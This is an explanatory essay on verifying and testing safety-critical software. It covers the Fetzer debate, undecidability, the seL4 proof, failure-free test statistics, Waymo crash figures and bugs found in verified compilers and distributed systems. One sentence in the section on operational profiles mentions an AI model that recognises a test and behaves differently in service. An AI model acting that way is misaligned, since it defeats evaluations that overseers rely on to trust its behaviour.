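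The charge that Fetzer had invented his opponents was not entirely fair. McCarthy, the creator of the programming language Lisp, disagreed with Fetzer's conclusion but described the goal of verification as eliminating the need to test a program on individual cases. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers Fetzer's argument valid only against someone who believes that verification makes all testing unnecessary. He observes that *E* = *mc*² is also a mathematical theorem, and that it describes dramatic physical effects.

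The logician Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, gave perhaps the clearest account of the disagreement. Both sides accepted that a proof can give certainty about a mathematical model, but not the same certainty about the thing modelled. They disagreed about how much this gap matters. According to Barwise, Fetzer's more careful critics held that engineers understand electronic circuits so well that the gap is negligible. They argued that if a physical logic gate had no useful relation to the mathematical function it implements, physical science would be impossible too. Others blamed both sides, saying that verifiers had oversold their work and that a proof shows only that certain kinds of error cannot occur.

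Barwise thought that mathematical models of computers are better than most models in applied mathematics, because people built the machines and know how they work. He worried more about modelling a system's surroundings. To prove that a program's algorithm is right for its task, engineers would have to model the people who use the system, including their beliefs, desires and physical abilities. Barwise considered this far harder than modelling a computer or the solar system.

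McCarthy made a similar distinction between two kinds of specification, using the example of a program that directs aircraft to land. One kind relates the program's outputs to its inputs. It might, for instance, require the program to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets such a specification is a purely mathematical question. The other kind might require the aircraft to land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios and pilots who follow instructions. Engineers can prove that the program meets this kind only within a theory of how the sensors, radios and pilots behave.

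Fetzer's argument is a general form of the wet road problem. It shows that no proof can remove all doubt about a physical system, but the same is true of calculations about bridges and satellite orbits, and the argument does not establish how large the doubt is. The doubt may be tiny for a processor that only has to add two numbers correctly, but for a tyre's grip in November it is large enough to leave open whether the vehicle will crash.

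### Edmonds and Bryson's case for experiment

Fetzer accepted that people can prove facts about algorithms. Edmonds and Bryson (2004), in *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods*, argued that mathematics limits even these proofs. They were concerned with multi-agent systems, in which many programs act independently and affect one another, and they posed two problems. The programming problem is whether a single program could turn any formal specification into a program that meets it. The checking problem is whether a single program could determine whether any given program meets any given specification.

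They answered no to both, because a solution to either problem would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose that a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. D runs for ever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

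Edmonds and Bryson linked this result to specifications through a smaller task. All possible programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and so can all possible inputs. For any number *n*, the task is to decide which of the first *n* programs finish on which of the first *n* inputs. The answers fit into a table of zeros and ones with *n* rows and *n* columns. A correct program for the task therefore exists for every *n*, since it only has to look up the answer in the right table, even if nobody knows which table is right. Any specification language that includes basic arithmetic can express the task.

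Suppose someone had a program that solved the programming problem. To find out whether program 7 finishes on input 12, they could write the specification for *n* = 12, let the solver produce the right table and read off the entry. The same method would work for every program and every input, so it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Someone with a program that solved the checking problem could generate all 2¹⁴⁴ possible tables of 12 rows and 12 columns and check them one by one until they found the right one. The search would take an extremely long time, but it would eventually end, so it would also solve the halting problem.

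Edmonds and Bryson described agents that do little more than pass tokens to one another, to show how simple a system with this difficulty can be. Each agent has a store of tokens, which grows by one at every time step, and a fixed list of plans. A plan may include giving single tokens to other agents, and it ends with a test of whether some agent's store is empty. The result determines which plan comes next.

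These agents can carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can perform. The proof uses an equally powerful but simpler machine with only two kinds of instruction. One adds one to a number, and the other subtracts one and then chooses the next instruction according to whether the result is zero. A separate agent represents each number, and a separate plan represents each instruction. An agent keeps its new token if its number should rise, gives one token to a dump agent if its number should stay the same, and gives away two if its number should fall.

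Rice's theorem covers properties of what a system computes, which are usually what an engineer wants to know about. Edmonds and Bryson cited it and inferred that no systematic procedure can determine whether an arbitrary system of this kind belongs to a given class, whatever the class is. That is too broad, because some classes don't depend on what the system computes. For example, a program can easily count the agents in a system and so pick out all the systems with fewer than five.

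Edmonds and Bryson also question the formal approach to specification, in which engineers agree on the goals, write a specification that would achieve them and build a system that meets it. They accept that this works in simple, stable settings, but they consider such settings increasingly rare. A fraud filter, for example, changes the kinds of fraud that people attempt, so its success can make its specification obsolete. Goals such as "responding to changing demands" are also much more abstract than program code. Nobody can guarantee that code meets a specification written in such abstract terms, and writing the specification in terms closer to the code leaves nobody sure that it achieves the goal.

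They distinguished three kinds of complexity that cause these difficulties:

| Kind of complexity | What it means | Consequence for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | No shortcut leads from the system's initial set-up to its behaviour | They have to run the system to see what it does |
| Semantic | Every formal description of the system is incomplete | They need a patchwork of models, each valid in its own context |
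| Analytic | The system does not divide into independent parts | A part that they study alone loses some of the behaviour it has in the whole |

Edmonds and Bryson therefore proposed that developers treat a program's intended behaviour as a hypothesis. Anyone publishing code for reuse would include testable predictions about it, along with the range of settings tested, the number of runs and the statistical significance of the results. Their example is a genetic algorithm, which searches for a solution by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates. One prediction might be the probability that it finds the only solution to a random problem of a stated size within a stated number of rounds. Other people could extend the tests to new problems or try to refute the predictions, and engineers would avoid relying on the code outside the tested range.

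### What the argument rules out

Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs and specifications, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program meets its specification. For example, a program that counts down from ten to zero and then stops will clearly finish, even though no program can determine in every case whether another program finishes. The braking proof uses arithmetic, so its specification belongs to the class for which Edmonds and Bryson showed that no general method exists. The proof still took only half a page, because the engineers chose the controller's rules with it in mind.

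Engineers rarely have to verify an arbitrary program. They can write the program and its proof together, and change the program if they cannot find a proof. Barwise remarked that in his limited experience such proofs seldom require great mathematical ingenuity, and that a program whose proof does require it is suspicious. A verification tool that fails to verify some correct programs can still be useful, and it is sound as long as it never accepts an incorrect one. No program can find every proof, but a computer can routinely check a finished formal proof step by step.

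Undecidability does not favour experiment over proof either. If a program is still running after an hour, a test cannot show whether it would have finished in the second hour. Edmonds and Bryson write that the only way to be sure of a complex system's behaviour is to try it, but Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs, never their absence, applies to such trials too. Paulson compares testing software with testing a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

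The halting problem is unsolvable only for machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so without outside input it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, a model checker could follow it until one of these happened, but the number of states makes this impractical. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

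This growth, known as state explosion, limits model checking far more often than undecidability does. The rounded model of the braking vehicle had 6,231 states. A model of two such vehicles, each with its own speed and distance, has about 39 million states, and a model of four has about 1.5 × 10¹⁵. A computer checking a billion states per second would need about 17 days for four vehicles and almost 300 years for five.

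Engineers deal with state explosion mainly by leaving out of the model whatever does not affect the property they want to check. Luckcuck describes a check that the memory set aside for messages waiting to pass between robot components never overflows. The model needed only the size of that memory and the rate at which each component sends messages, so it could leave out what the robots were doing. Theorem proving can avoid enumerating states altogether. The braking proof, for instance, concerns one vehicle and the nearest stationary obstacle, and it holds however many other obstacles stand behind that one.

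Edmonds and Bryson's argument about specifications is stronger, and it does not depend on undecidability. Someone with a machine that solved the halting problem still would not know what next year's fraud will look like. Barwise reached much the same conclusion about modelling users, although he was defending program verification. But a published prediction that a filter catches 99% of fraudulent messages also becomes unreliable once fraudsters adapt to the filter.

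Edmonds and Bryson wanted to keep formal methods but called for a better balance. They admitted that the purely formal approach they criticised was a "straw man", since everyone debugs their programs. In *How Formal Logic Can Fail to be Useful*, Edmonds objected to researchers who invent a logic for describing agents and never use it to infer anything substantial, but he wrote that he had nothing against logic. In *On Engineering and Emergence*, Fromm (2006) supported the proposal for testable hypotheses but thought that experiment alone could not be enough. He argued that without a formal statement of the goal to narrow the search, engineers would have too many possible systems to try.

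Their proposal also suits proofs. The braking proof depends on the hypothesis that the brakes always slow the vehicle by at least 5 m/s every second. If the manufacturer published this hypothesis with the proof, along with a list of the tyres, temperatures and road surfaces used in its brake tests, a buyer in a rainy country would know that the guarantee might not hold there.

### The seL4 kernel

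The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, proved that its C code always behaves as the kernel's abstract specification requires. A kernel has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the computer. seL4 is the best-known counterexample to pessimism about proof, such as Edmonds and Bryson's prediction that attempts to mechanise programming formally would fail except in the simplest cases.

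Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, says the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and left out the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or roughly 27 lines for each verified line of C, and would fill about 3,500 printed pages. People wrote it by hand, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked it. By comparison, the group puts the machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, a result about colouring maps, at about 60,000 lines.

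Designing, documenting, programming and verifying seL4 took about 25 person-years, or 300 verified lines per person-year. The 25 person-years include a good deal of new research and tool development, so a second project of the same kind should take less work.

A proof this large would be of limited use if every change to the kernel made it worthless. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that they kept the proof up to date for almost a decade while the kernel's requirements, design and code changed.

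The kernel example refutes the view that useful software is too complicated to verify. It is much weaker evidence against the argument about changing surroundings, because a kernel is an unusually favourable case. Engineers can specify precisely how it should share out memory and processor time and control which programs can communicate, but nobody has a comparable specification for a fraud filter.

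Even a verified kernel needs testing. The seL4 project's website lists one test suite for performance and another for functions. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, one of the kernel's developers, what the team still tests. Klein's list includes code that the proof assumes is correct, versions of the kernel that the proof does not cover, timing, and how the kernel works with other software. The team also tests verified code to check that the specification describes what people intended.

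### Proofs written by AI systems

People wrote the 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof, and few organisations could repeat this effort for a large program. At 300 lines of code per person-year, verifying a million-line program would take more than 3,300 person-years. AI systems that write proofs as well as code could reduce this work, and proof assistants make it fairly safe to use them. A sound proof assistant checks each step in the same way whoever wrote it, so a mistake by an AI system wastes time but does not produce a false theorem. Rushby described the same arrangement in 2009, in which an untrusted program searches for a proof and a small, trusted program checks the record of it.

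In 1989 McCarthy named two main obstacles to progress in verification. Programmers needed more help from computers in constructing proofs and better ways to write specifications, especially for programs that interact with the world. AI systems can do much of the work of constructing proofs. They can also draft specifications, but a proof checker cannot determine whether a draft expresses what people want.

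Suppose an AI system has to write a braking controller and prove that the distance *d* never becomes negative. It represents distances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In several proof assistants, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. With this definition, *d* can never be negative whatever the vehicle does, so the system can prove the theorem even for a controller that never brakes. The proof assistant will accept the proof because every step is valid.

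An engineer could find this mistake by following Rushby's advice to try proving something that should be false, such as that a vehicle without brakes is safe. Another AI system could suggest and run such challenges. But someone still has to decide which results are acceptable, and for many questions about the vehicle, the right answer depends on what people are willing to accept. They have to choose whether the vehicle should allow for braking of 3 m/s² or 1 m/s², how close it may come to a pedestrian, and how much these choices may slow traffic.

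## How much can be concluded from tests and operating experience?

Nobody can completely specify a component such as the lift camera, so most of the evidence for it has to come from trials. The conclusions engineers can draw depend on how they chose those trials.

### Finding faults and estimating a failure rate

A tester who wants to find faults looks where they are likely to be. For the camera, this means testing with thin leads, dark clothes against a dark floor and low sun. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that software errors are more likely at the limits of a parameter's range, and that they cluster. In one numerical library, typically 80% of the components showed no defect. A tester who finds one fault should therefore look for others in the same component.

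The failure rate in such tests is a poor estimate of the failure rate in service, because the tester deliberately chose hard cases. If the camera gets 50 out of 1,000 difficult pictures wrong, it might still fail only once in 100,000 real demands.

To estimate the failure rate, a tester instead draws cases at random from the operational profile. Most of these cases are routine, so the tests find faults slowly. If the camera fails on one real demand in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 random tests will all pass.

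In other branches of engineering, one harsh test can serve both purposes. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that software lacks this continuity because particular combinations of events make it fail, whether the load is high or low. A program that handles ten messages at once may fail on five. They therefore regard stress testing of software mainly as a debugging aid.

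### The rule for tests without failures

Suppose that the camera fails on each demand with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier demands. Its chance of passing *n* random trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The engineers want to claim that the failure probability is below *p*, so they make the test long enough that a camera as bad as this would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

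Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 demands with 95% confidence, the camera has to pass about 30,000 trials without a failure. The 95% means that a camera that doesn't meet the claim would fail this test at least 95% of the time. It is not necessarily the probability that this camera meets the claim.

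For 99% confidence, the factor of 3 becomes 4.6, and the camera needs 46,000 trials. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists both factors for the safety levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. If a system runs continuously, hours take the place of trials. With the factor of 3, a limit of one failure in 100 million hours requires 300 million hours without a failure.

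A good system can easily fail this test. A camera that fails on average once in 30,000 demands is three times as reliable as the claim requires, but it has only about a 37% chance of passing all 30,000 trials. To have a 95% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 585,000 demands. Engineers can plan a test that allows one failure, but it needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

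### Why tests cannot reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated in 1993 how long such tests would take for aircraft software. They worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, and their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. This is ten times stricter than the usual limit for catastrophic failures in aviation, which comes from the flying hours of a whole fleet. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. With several copies on test at once, the average wait for the first failure is shorter:

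| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure | Failure-free running needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | 34,200 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 342 years |

The last column applies the factor of 3 to the waiting times, which come from Butler and Finelli. They thought that the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies on test.

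Running tests faster than real time can greatly shorten testing for systems that receive inputs infrequently. A flight controller reads its sensors ten or more times a second, so a ten-hour mission contains at least 360,000 chances to fail, and the failure probability for each input must be correspondingly small. A system that receives one input a day has far fewer chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs per second, but 1.32 years for one that receives one input per day. This is why testing can support a useful claim about a reactor protection system, which seldom has to act, but not about a flight controller. Butler and Finelli warned that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking the answers also takes time.

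Some systems may well reach extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches that reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large failure in January 1990. The switches' owners learned this by operating many copies over many years, but the builders of a new aircraft need the evidence before it carries passengers.

### Why removing faults does not close the gap

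Developers usually fix a program when it fails, so later versions should be more reliable than earlier ones. A reliability-growth model fits a formula to the history of failures and repairs and predicts the failure rate after the latest repair. If the prediction is right, developers may not need to test the final version for as long.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the share of inputs that made the program fail fell as follows:

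| Repairs so far | Inputs that cause a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 4 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.12% |
| 6 | 0.077% |

A straight line fits the logarithms of these figures fairly well, and its slope means that each repair divides the failure rate by about four. The one-in-a-billion target, spread over 360,000 inputs, allows a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted line, the developers would reach this target after removing 23 faults. But after 22 repairs, the program would fail so rarely that finding the 23rd fault would take an average of 1.07 × 10¹⁴ inputs, or about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

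These figures depend on the generous assumption that a line fitted to six points remains accurate while the failure rate falls by another factor of more than 10¹¹. Butler and Finelli also considered a slow system that receives one input a minute, has a limit of one failure in a billion hours, and can be tested a thousand times faster than real time. Finding the last fault would still take between 19 and 66 years.

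Littlewood and Strigini explain why the returns from debugging diminish. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so developers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves the program less. In tests of one command-and-control system, the total running time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

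A repair can also add a fault, and nothing limits how serious that fault might be. For some large systems, the evidence suggests that repairs eventually become as likely to make the software worse as better. Even so, growth models often give accurate predictions for modest targets, and developers can check earlier predictions against later failures to see which model to trust.

### What a clean record predicts

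If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, how likely is it to survive another 1,000? Littlewood and Strigini answered this with Bayesian statistics, in which probabilities describe an observer's beliefs and Bayes's theorem shows how new evidence should change them.

Let *λ* be the program's failure rate per hour, which the observer does not know. A program with rate *λ* survives *t*₀ hours with probability exp(−*λt*₀). Suppose that before the test the observer considers every value of *λ* equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, Bayes's theorem weights each value by its chance of producing this result. The weights have to add up to 1, so they become *t*₀ exp(−*λt*₀). The chance of surviving another *t* hours is the average of exp(−*λt*) over these weights:

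∫ exp(−*λt*) · *t*₀ exp(−*λt*₀) d*λ* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*), with *λ* running from zero to infinity.

When *t* equals *t*₀, the result is ½, so after 1,000 failure-free hours the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Its chance of surviving another 10,000 is only about 9%. For a 99% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, it would need 99,000 failure-free hours. The same weights give a 95% probability that *λ* is below 3/*t*₀, so in this case the Bayesian calculation gives the same factor of 3 as the rule for failure-free tests.

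The weak point is the starting belief, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible. This gives far more weight to programs that fail many times an hour than to good ones, and Littlewood and Strigini admitted that it was rather unrealistic. So they also asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the program had a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the observer had to believe beforehand that the chance was 46%, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

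Engineers can use other evidence that the program is correct to justify a stronger starting belief, but a good record on earlier projects adds only limited support. If a development method has met its target in all of *n* projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 11/12, so the chance of missing the target is still one in twelve. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

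### What the calculations assume

The trials have to follow the operational profile, and a small mismatch can matter. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that inputs must have the same distribution in testing as in later use. They describe software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The maker's records contain no such combination. If it occurs once in 1,000 demands at a new customer's site, the software will fail about once in 1,000 demands there, even after millions of failure-free trials elsewhere.

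A mismatch between the test and operating profiles that affects one demand in 1,000 can add at most one failure per 1,000 demands. This bound is more usable than a requirement that the profiles be identical, which would rule out almost every real test. To claim a failure rate of one in 10,000, engineers therefore need to know the operating profile to well within one demand in 10,000, which is a severe requirement for a camera in a public building.

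The operational profile also includes the software's surroundings. Ladkin and Littlewood report that one developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. An AI model that recognises a test and behaves differently in service also breaks the assumption that test conditions match those in service.

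The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ is valid only if the trials are independent and *p* is constant. Software that remembers earlier inputs can violate both conditions. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs, and gives a wrong result when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. It would pass 30,000 trials, and then 35,535 more, before failing on the next. For the same reason, running a million copies for an hour each is not equivalent to running one copy for a million hours.

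Engineers can often restore independence by returning the system to a fixed state after each demand, as they do with some nuclear protection systems. Otherwise, they can count everything from start-up to shutdown as one trial. The sequence of inputs may then be so long that it never occurs twice, which makes it very hard to show that past and future runs follow the same profile. Even a restart may not clear everything. Ladkin and Littlewood note that Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help it generate random numbers.

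A failure-free record also applies only to one version of the software on one type of hardware. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count of operating hours after any change unless the developers can justify keeping the earlier data. They compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing with one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had all ten faults repaired. Neither has a known fault, but they would expect further failures only from the repaired one. A company that updates its software every month may never collect enough hours on any version to support a strong claim about it.

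Finally, testers need a reliable way to tell right results from wrong ones, which software engineers call a test oracle. If the oracle detects only 90% of failures, 30,000 trials with no detected failures support a limit of about 1.1 failures in 10,000 demands instead of 1. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal that kind. For instance, the people who label the camera's pictures may overlook the same thin lead that the camera misses.

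Cheap computing has made this problem more important. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers can now simulate very large numbers of tests, so their doubts shift from the number of tests to the simulator and the oracle. They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on the reliability that anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect about it.

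Daniels and Tudor are more sceptical. They reject the analogy with random hardware failures because software does not wear out, and a program that fails on an input will fail whenever exactly the same circumstances recur. Standards also differ. IEC 61508 includes a table of failure-free hours, whereas the aviation standard DO-178C gives no guidance on using software failure rates, on the grounds that the available methods do not provide enough confidence.

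Butler and Finelli had already answered part of the objection by pointing out that even unchanging software fails unpredictably, because its inputs arrive unpredictably. The leap-day and counter examples show how easily the assumptions fail, and are good reasons to distrust a manufacturer that only counts operating hours. But they do not refute the calculation for a protection system that returns to the same state after every demand and whose demands engineers understand well.

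### Test miles and automated vehicles

Automated driving is a severe test of these methods, because fatal crashes are rare and the operational profile includes everything that happens on a road. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the failure-free rule to it in 2016. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

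3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

This is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. If deaths do occur, estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 of them, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the vehicles are really 20% safer than people, an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths, so they need much less driving, with 3.9 million failure-free miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the vehicles.

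Fleets have since become far larger than 100 vehicles. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of people driving passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same areas, and gives more weight to the districts where its own vehicles drive most. It counts crashes whoever was at fault. Its published percentages and differences imply roughly these numbers:

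| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference in serious injuries. With three crashes observed, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying average over this distance runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even the upper end is 85% below the human figure. The reduction in injuries with Waymo's vehicles is smaller in front-to-rear collisions (48%) than at intersections (96%).

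Earlier results also showed fewer serious injuries. Waymo's peer-reviewed 2025 study covers 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives its reduction in suspected serious injuries as 85%. Waymo later reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes, and Waymo (2026) put the figure at 94% after more than 220 million miles. Each total includes the earlier miles, so the results are not independent.

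Waymo analyses its own record, but it takes its crash data from reports that American law requires and publishes the data for others to check. Choosing a fair comparison is a harder problem, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars. On the age of the cars, Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with the company. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than vehicles from the model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than all vehicles. Nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone, so more driving by Waymo would not settle how it compares with them.

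Police records of human driving are also incomplete. Waymo raises the human figure for all injuries to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report, but it does not adjust the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Minor collisions are even harder to compare because about 60% of property-damage crashes go unreported. Since June 2025, Waymo has focused its public display on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), but it still offers data on minor collisions for download.

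It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely support a claim that they do. Waymo says that it has not driven enough to test for a difference and reports deaths together with serious injuries. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 11 billion miles would be needed, but that figure assumes an improvement of only 20%. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the national one, it would have an 87% chance of passing a test that allowed at most two deaths in about 580 million miles. At around 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance in about a year and a half. However, the national rate includes freeways, so a fair test would need a rate for the streets that Waymo uses.

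Dividing the data by city quickly weakens the evidence. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction from the human rate. But human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the 8.6 million miles that Waymo drove there, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, where the human rate implies about ten such crashes, having none is strong evidence that Waymo's fleet is safer.

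The record also cannot support conclusions about conditions it hardly covers. Waymo excludes freeways because it has driven too little on them, and the cities where it operates have no appreciable snowfall. Its figures for human drivers do not account for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

The software changed during those 271 million miles, and Waymo pools all the releases to obtain enough data. The result describes the fleet's past performance across versions and provides little information about a version installed last week. If an update doubled the rate of serious-injury crashes, the expected number in four weeks and 16 million miles would rise from about 0.2 to 0.4, and most likely none would occur. If the rate of crashes with any injury also doubled, the expected number would rise from about 11 to 21. The company would probably notice that increase,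 but only after people had been hurt. Waymo therefore uses a separate safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and uses the crash record to check that decision after the vehicles are on the road.

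## How do experiments check proofs and formal models?

Counting failures, as Waymo does with crashes, requires no knowledge of how a system works inside. Engineers who also have a proof can aim their tests at whatever the proof leaves open. A proof shows that a model meets a specification, and for the braking controller this leaves three questions that tests can help to answer:

- Does the running code match the model? Engineers can give the same speeds and distances to the program and to the proved rule, and look for cases in which one brakes and the other does not.
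- Do the model's assumptions match the world? They can measure how quickly the vehicle slows down on wet and dry roads.
- Does the specification say what people meant? They can let people ride in the vehicle and ask whether it stops too close to pedestrians.

Tony Hoare claimed in 1969 that people could deduce everything about a program from its text, but he later asked how software had become so reliable without proof. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2019), in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, report his suggestion that testing, inspection and better programming languages must have accounted for much of that reliability. Studies of verified software give some idea of how much testing adds once a proof exists.

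### Random programs and a verified compiler

A compiler translates a program's text into instructions that a processor can run. If it translates wrongly, a correct program misbehaves, and a proof about the text, such as the original seL4 proof, does not rule this out. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved most of its translation steps correct.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years looking for compiler bugs with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. This method, called differential testing, needs no test oracle, because if two compilers give different results for the same program, at least one of them is wrong. With three or more compilers, testers can suspect the one in the minority, although the majority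 could in principle be wrong.

The comparison works only if each program has exactly one correct output. The C standard leaves the effect of 191 kinds of operation undefined and allows several options in another 52 cases, so a program that relies on any of these can produce different outputs under two correct compilers. Most of the complexity in Csmith's 40,000 lines of code comes from avoiding such programs.

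Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255.

CompCert also produced wrong translations, but the bugs were in parts that its proof did not cover. In a passage quoted in the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), the researchers added that the version under development in early 2011 was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations, even after about six years of processor time. The bugs they had found in the middle stages of every other compiler were absent from CompCert.

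This is good evidence that the proof had removed a class of bugs, because the same tests found such bugs in every other compiler tested. The tests don't show how often CompCert fails in ordinary use, since Csmith's programs do not resemble the ones people write. At the time they contained no text strings, fractional numbers or functions that call themselves. Yang and colleagues also pointed out that a verified compiler is only as good as its formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions, which are complex and prone to error.

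### Bugs at the edges of a proof

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in distributed systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. The copies must stay consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. The study examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar), each with between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code.

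The researchers read the code and specifications, disturbed the network and file system while the software ran, and checked whether each bug they found in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that a single read always returned a client's whole request, and failed when it received only part of one |
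| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, IronFleet's tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that the system carries out each request exactly once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

One of the bugs in Chapar shows how a proof's guarantee can fail when an assumption is false. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates using UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. In the researchers' test, a user stores "NA" in a record and then replaces it with "Request". A second user reads "Request" and stores "Reply" in another record. The network then delivers a second copy of the "NA" update, which changes "Request" back to "NA". A third user sees a reply to a request that seems never to have existed, the kind of inconsistency the proof was meant to rule out.

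Fonseca and colleagues searched for bugs in the verified protocols over more than eight months and found none. They also analysed known bugs in unverified distributed systems and found many protocol bugs, even in mature systems. In the verified systems, the components that did contain bugs typically had only a few hundred lines, so testers know where to look. The researchers built a toolkit to test these components, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

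Rushby considered wrongly formalised specifications a greater danger than gaps in a proof's coverage, but in this study the gaps caused more than five times as many bugs. The study covered only three prototypes and 16 bugs, too few to settle which danger is greater. It also excluded bugs in the core of the proof tools, so it does not contradict his view that these are rare.

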